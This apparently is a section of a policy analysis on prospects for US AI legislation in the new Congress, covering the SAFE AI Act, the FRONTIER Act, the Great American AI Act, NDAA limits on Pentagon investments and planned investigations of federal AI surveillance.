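According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will have at least 259 House seats when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, but they will still need Republican votes to override a veto. Bills not passed by then will have to start again. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) thinks the threat of a veto could produce a moderate law. That threat is less likely to produce strong limits on the president, who would have to sign them.

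The SAFE AI Act comes closest to combining emergency power with limits on it. Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes "targeted emergency authority" against models that pose a serious and immediate danger, together with due process. U.S. states could adopt stronger rules. The sponsors are still writing the bill, and its protection for companies will depend on details such as the deadline for an appeal.

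The FRONTIER Act mainly regulates companies. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it would require developers of the largest models to publish safety information, report incidents and accept outside review. The bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

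It grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the draft with the three-year expiry date. The draft would also establish CAISI in law and give it $300 million over three years, making it harder for a president to abolish. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, notes that the draft would order a study of jawboning, in which officials put informal pressure on companies. The study would not stop the pressure, but it could give Congress evidence to support a ban.

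The annual defence bill may be a better way to impose limits, because presidents find it hard to veto. In *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*, Williams (2026) reported in June that a Senate panel wanted to limit the Pentagon's direct investments in companies, create a board to oversee those investments and require briefings. These measures would reduce the risk that officials use shareholdings to reward allies. The Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, wants the 2027 bill to include safety, ethical and legal safeguards for military AI.

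Democrats can begin investigations in January without the president's signature. They plan to examine federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools, among other subjects. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. But if several committees each examine one agency, they could miss data or models that the agencies share.
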